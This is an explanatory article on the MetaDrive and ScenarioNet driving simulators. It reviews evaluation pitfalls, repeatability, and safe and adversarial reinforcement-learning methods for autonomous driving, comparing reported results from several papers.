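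The main MetaDrive result of *Seeing Before Colliding* also disappeared. In that paper, adding a vision-language model cut the rate of catastrophes (episodes with a cost above 100) at medium difficulty from 41% to 26%. The paper presented these figures as coming from the corrected pool, but Tetteh and Fleming now attribute them to a pool of 100. In their new evaluation, the rate was 26% without the vision-language model and 28% with it. The pool size may not be the reason, because the new evaluation also changed other things, including the trained policies.

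The remainder rule probably came from code used with MetaDrive rather than from the simulator itself. According to MetaDrive's documentation, the user chooses a first seed and a number of scenarios, and the environment uses the seeds in that range. ALF, a separate RL library that can run MetaDrive, also describes a seed range set when the environment is created. Tetteh and Fleming now describe the rule as part of their evaluation procedure. The "default" pool of 100 also seems to come from outside MetaDrive, because the simulator's *Configuration* page gives a default of 1.

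There is no evidence that the original MetaDrive and ScenarioNet experiments had this fault, and the 2022 results count against it. Under the faulty rule, a policy trained on one map would have been tested on that same map, because any whole number divided by 1 leaves a remainder of 0. Its training and test scores would then have been about equal, but the developers found a large gap.

Using separate seed ranges for training and testing avoids the problem. PGDrive came with fixed ranges, with seeds 0 to 199 for testing, 200 to 999 for validation (choosing settings without using the test set) and 1000 upwards for training.

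MetaDrive allows only one running simulator per process, so the documentation recommends testing in a separate process or closing the training environment first.

### How repeatable are the scores?

Separate seeds don't guarantee a repeatable test. MetaDrive can redraw the traffic at every reset, so the same seed may give the same map with different cars. Tetteh and Fleming also found that a simulator keeps some of its state from one episode to the next, so a policy's score can depend on which episodes came before. They fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode, and five episodes repeated this way gave identical results.

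Results also vary between training runs. At the hardest setting, Tetteh and Fleming trained two groups of policies with the same configuration. On the four training seeds the groups shared, the groups' catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement Tetteh and Fleming report for their method at that setting, based on ten training runs.

The 2022 and 2023 generalization experiments used five runs per setting. They measured success rather than catastrophes, so the 11.5-point figure doesn't directly apply to them. Still, a difference of a few points between two of their training sets would be weak evidence that one was better.

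## How the simulators are used to train safer driving

A policy can reach its destination on an unfamiliar road and still collide several times. Researchers have used MetaDrive to test three ways of preventing collisions: penalizing the policy for them, giving it a supervisor that can take over, and surrounding it with cars that try to hit it.

### Putting a price on collisions

The 2022 reward, given earlier, pays almost entirely for progress. At 36 km/h, the ego vehicle covers 1 metre in a step of a tenth of a second and earns

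1 + 0.1 × (36 ÷ 80) = 1.045

In the generalization experiments, the 5-point crash penalty therefore equalled the reward for only about five metres of driving, though the car also lost any reward it would have earned on the rest of the route.

The obstacle benchmark has different rules. It places obstacles on the generated roads, and a car that hits something keeps driving. MetaDrive records collisions as a separate cost, which rises by 1 for each time step in which the car is hitting a vehicle, an obstacle, a sidewalk or a building. A long scrape should therefore add more to this cost than a brief knock.

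Someone then has to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. Reward shaping subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed rate. The Lagrangian method instead sets a limit d on the average cost per episode and lets training find the rate. Its objective is

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of the average of R − λ × (C − d)

where R is the episode's total reward, C its total cost and λ the price of a collision. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls back towards zero.

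Suppose the cost limit d is 1. A fast policy earns a reward of 320 with a cost of 3, and a careful one earns 305 with a cost of 1. At λ = 5, the fast policy scores 320 − 5 × (3 − 1) = 310, which is higher than the careful policy's 305. But the fast policy's cost is over the limit, so λ keeps rising. At λ = 10, the fast policy scores 300 and the careful one still scores 305, so training now favors careful driving.

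In practice λ tends to overshoot and swing back. For SAC, the developers damped this with a PID controller, which also accounts for how long the cost has been over the limit and how fast it is changing.

They trained each RL method for 500,000 steps and tested it on unseen maps. Besides reward shaping and the Lagrangian method, they tried constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost at each policy update. Two other methods learned only from 36,000 steps of recorded human driving. Behavior cloning copies the human's actions, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the future reward from each action, with lower estimates for actions missing from the recordings. The last column below divides cost by reward.

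| Method | Success rate | Cost per episode | Reward | Cost per 100 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 0.80 | 3.38 | 327 | 1.0 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 0.71 | 1.90 | 324 | 0.6 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 0.21 | 3.33 | 197 | 1.7 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.48 | 1.82 | 270 | 0.7 |
| CPO | 0.21 | 1.71 | 194 | 0.9 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.01 | 1.00 | 102 | 1.0 |
| CQL | 0.11 | 6.82 | 156 | 4.4 |

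With SAC, the Lagrangian method cut the cost by 44% but lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. With PPO, it improved both. The two Lagrangian methods and CPO each had a cost limit of 1, but all exceeded it by at least 70% in the test. The developers report that Lagrangian SAC kept to its limit during training. The method enforces the limit only on the training roads, and the caution it produced there didn't fully carry over to new ones.

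Behavior cloning had the lowest cost, but it almost never reached its destination, and a car that drives less far has less opportunity to hit anything. Reward is roughly the number of metres driven, so the last column approximates the collision rate for the distance covered. By that measure, behavior cloning was no safer than SAC with reward shaping.

Another experiment varied the number of training scenes for the two PPO methods. With few scenes, both methods had a high cost in testing even when their cost in training was low. More varied training scenes narrowed the gap. Safe behavior can therefore overfit to the training scenes, just as route-following does, and a low collision count on the training roads is poor evidence of safe driving elsewhere.

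### Letting a supervisor take over

The developers concluded that researchers should build safety constraints into the policy instead of shaping rewards and costs by hand. They gave two of their own methods as examples, in which a supervisor steps in before the learner crashes.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses an already trained policy, called the guardian, to supervise the learner. At each step, the guardian computes the probability that it would choose the learner's action. If that probability is too low, the guardian drives instead. The learner trains on both its own driving and the guardian's.

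The learner collects reward while the guardian drives, so it can gain reward by provoking takeovers. EGPO discourages this by using the Lagrangian method to limit the number of takeovers. When the researchers removed this part, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, and in testing, without the guardian, it never reached a destination.

After about 200,000 steps on 100 training scenes, EGPO succeeded in 85% of test episodes on 50 other scenes, with a cost of 0.56. Lagrangian SAC succeeded in 65%, with a cost of 2.21. The EGPO learner nearly matched its guardian's 86% success rate, with less than half the guardian's cost of 1.26.

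EGPO recorded almost no safety violations during training, but that total leaves out the guardian's crashes while it learned to drive through a long run of Lagrangian PPO. EGPO depends on having a good driver to begin with, since weaker guardians, with success rates of 60% and 30%, made training more dangerous and produced worse learners.

Behavior cloning also did better in these experiments than the MetaDrive developers later suggested. They cited the EGPO work as finding that it reached only 13% success. Peng and colleagues reported 57% success and a cost of 0.13, so the 13% probably comes from the wrong column. The cloned policy had the lowest cost of any they tested, although it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO.

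In human-AI copilot optimization (HACO), the supervisor is a person with a steering wheel and pedals. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, gave the policy no reward from the simulator at all. It learns to value the human's action above the one the human overrode, and to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The penalty for a takeover, charged only on its first step, is

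1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the human's)

with each action treated as an arrow whose two coordinates are steering and throttle or brake. The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

The formula allows for slow human reactions. By the time the person takes over, the policy may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty would punish that correction. With a flat penalty of 1, the car learned to stay where it started. But the formula does not account for the length of the arrows, so if neither driver is steering, a light touch on the brake counts as full agreement with an emergency stop.

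The researchers compared HACO with ordinary RL on 50 training and 50 test scenes.

| | HACO | SAC, Lagrangian | SAC, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Collisions in training | 30 | 1,840 | 2,760 |
| Test success rate | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Test cost per episode | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

HACO had about 60 times fewer collisions in training than Lagrangian SAC, mostly because its training was shorter. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 collisions and Lagrangian SAC had 1.8. These rates slightly understate HACO's advantage, because Lagrangian SAC's average includes a long period after it had learned the basics. Still, the human seems to have helped mainly by speeding up learning. This required about 50 minutes of the human's attention and 8,316 steps of human driving.

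The finished policy was no safer than the others. It also drove slowly and yielded often at intersections, which the researchers attributed to the human expert's habit of braking to get out of dangerous situations. The policy still had much to learn from the expert, who had a success rate of 0.98 and a cost of 0.16 when tested alone.

Some of the group's comparisons are less independent than they look. The EGPO, HACO and MetaDrive papers report identical test results for CPO, although they describe training runs of about 200,000, 1 million and 500,000 steps respectively. The group probably ran CPO once and reused the figures.

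*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) continues this approach by treating a takeover as a sign of which behavior the human prefers.

### Replacing the supervisor with a calculation

A controller can also supervise the policy. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR-Flow, which checks each action against a model of the car before carrying it out. If the predicted path comes too close to an obstacle, the controller finds a safer target and steers towards it. Like HACO, SOAR-Flow trains the policy to need fewer corrections over time.

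The policy first learned from a controller's driving on 10 MetaDrive seeds, then practiced on 20 others for a million steps. Its average cost during training was 0.18. In tests without the safety check, it reached its destination every time with zero cost. When the researchers tested it with the check on, the check corrected 0.72% of its actions.

The researchers tested the policy on the same 20 seeds it had trained on, so its perfect score on the obstacle benchmark is little evidence of how it would drive on new roads. The fixed controller, which did no learning, also scored 100% with zero cost. Even without the safety check, the policy only chose a nearby point to aim for, and a conventional controller worked out the steering and speed.

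Trials on a small real vehicle were a better test of generalization. On a bend with two obstacles that the researchers had kept out of training, SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 of 20 trials (95%) and the fixed controller in 17 (85%).

### Training against dangerous drivers

Supervision makes practice safer, but it doesn't supply more dangerous situations, which are rare in recorded traffic. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), short for closed-loop adversarial training, created them by altering Waymo recordings. Zhou and several of MetaDrive's developers worked on it.

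CAT keeps the first second of a nine-second recording and gives one other car a new path for the remaining eight. A neural network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 possible paths. CAT scores each one by multiplying three things:

score = (plausibility of the path) × (likelihood of the ego vehicle's path) × (collision term)

The prediction network provides the plausibility term. For the ego vehicle, CAT takes the policy's five most recent drives through the same scene, weights each by how likely the policy was to drive that way, and sums the results. The collision term is 0 if the cars never touch and 0.99ᵏ if they first touch at time step k. Later collisions count for less because predictions become less certain over time.

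In an invented example, the ego vehicle keeps its speed with likelihood 0.8 and slows down with likelihood 0.2. The other car has three possible paths. If it cuts in, it hits the ego vehicle at step 20, but only if the ego vehicle has kept its speed. If it swerves across the road, it hits the ego vehicle at step 10 in either case.

| Other car's path | Plausibility | Likelihood of an ego path that it hits | Collision term | Score |
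|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts in | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.164 |
| Swerves across the road | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

CAT selects the cut-in because real drivers rarely swerve that way, even though the swerve is more certain to cause a crash. As the policy learns to slow down for cut-ins, its recent drives change and so does the best attack, which is the "closed loop" in CAT's name.

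Generating attacks during training is practical only if it is quick. CAT took an average of 3.3 seconds per scene, while STRIVE, an earlier method, took 153. For 10,000 episodes, CAT would need a little over nine hours and STRIVE nearly 18 days. The two methods caused crashes with a trained policy at similar rates, 69% for CAT and 66% for STRIVE.

Zhang and colleagues split 500 Waymo scenes into 400 for training and 100 for testing, and trained policies in four ways. One of these, "attacks prepared in advance", uses generated paths that don't adapt to the policy.

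| Training traffic | Crashes, replayed traffic | Route completion, replayed | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

The hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but the policies became overly cautious and completed less of their routes. CAT reduced crashes more and barely changed route completion in replayed traffic.

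The larger improvement, from 43.3% to 28.2%, is weaker evidence because CAT also generated the adversarial test, so its policies had practiced against the same kind of attack. The replayed test is fairer because, if anything, it favored the policies trained on replayed recordings, and CAT's policies still beat them by 6.5 percentage points. Some of the remaining crashes may be false ones caused by log replay.

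CAT attacks with only one car at a time. It has no dangerous pedestrians or cyclists, because these would need a different prediction network.

### Can anyone avoid the crash?

An attacking car can move plausibly and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a crash, for example by swerving into it from the next lane. Every action then ends in the same penalty, so the policy learns nothing useful and may even learn to drive timidly everywhere.

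In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such cases from CAT-style training. Their method, AlignADV, runs each altered scene with a rule-based expert driver that is given every other car's future path. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The researchers then retrained the path-prediction network to favor solvable attacks, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples.

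The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, while the average closest time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained dangerous. Only 4% of the paths were unsolvable to begin with, but that figure probably understates the problem in CAT. It appears to cover all candidate paths, since the totals match 32 candidates for each of the study's 480 scenes. CAT picks the candidate that looks most likely to cause a crash, which is more likely than average to be unsolvable.

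The expert is an imperfect test of whether a driver could handle a scene. It mostly responds to danger by braking, or by accelerating away from a car behind, so it may fail where a well-timed swerve would work. It also has information about the future, so it may succeed in a scene that no ordinary driver could handle.

AlignADV also changes how often each scene comes up. A second network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, based partly on how the policy acts in 149 standard situations. A scene with a 20% predicted chance of success comes up four times as often as one with an 80% chance. This focus on failures would be wasteful if many of the hardest scenes were impossible.

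Mei and colleagues trained on 382 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and tested on 98 others. The table shows the resulting crash rates beside the original CAT results.

| Study and training method | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: replay | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| Mei and colleagues: replay | 18.7% | 40.3% |
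| Mei and colleagues: CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Mei and colleagues: solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Mei and colleagues: solvable attacks and new sampling | 11.8% | 31.4% |

CAT helped again, but by much less. The improvement was 2.7 percentage points in normal traffic, compared with 6.5 originally, and 4.5 in adversarial traffic, compared with 15.2. The scenes differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the original figures were somewhat optimistic.

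Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. Adding the new sampling lowered it by another 3 points. The full method got the crash rate below 16% in about 564,000 training steps, compared with 950,000 for CAT. Mei and colleagues didn't test the new sampling with CAT's original attacks, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depends on the scenes being solvable.
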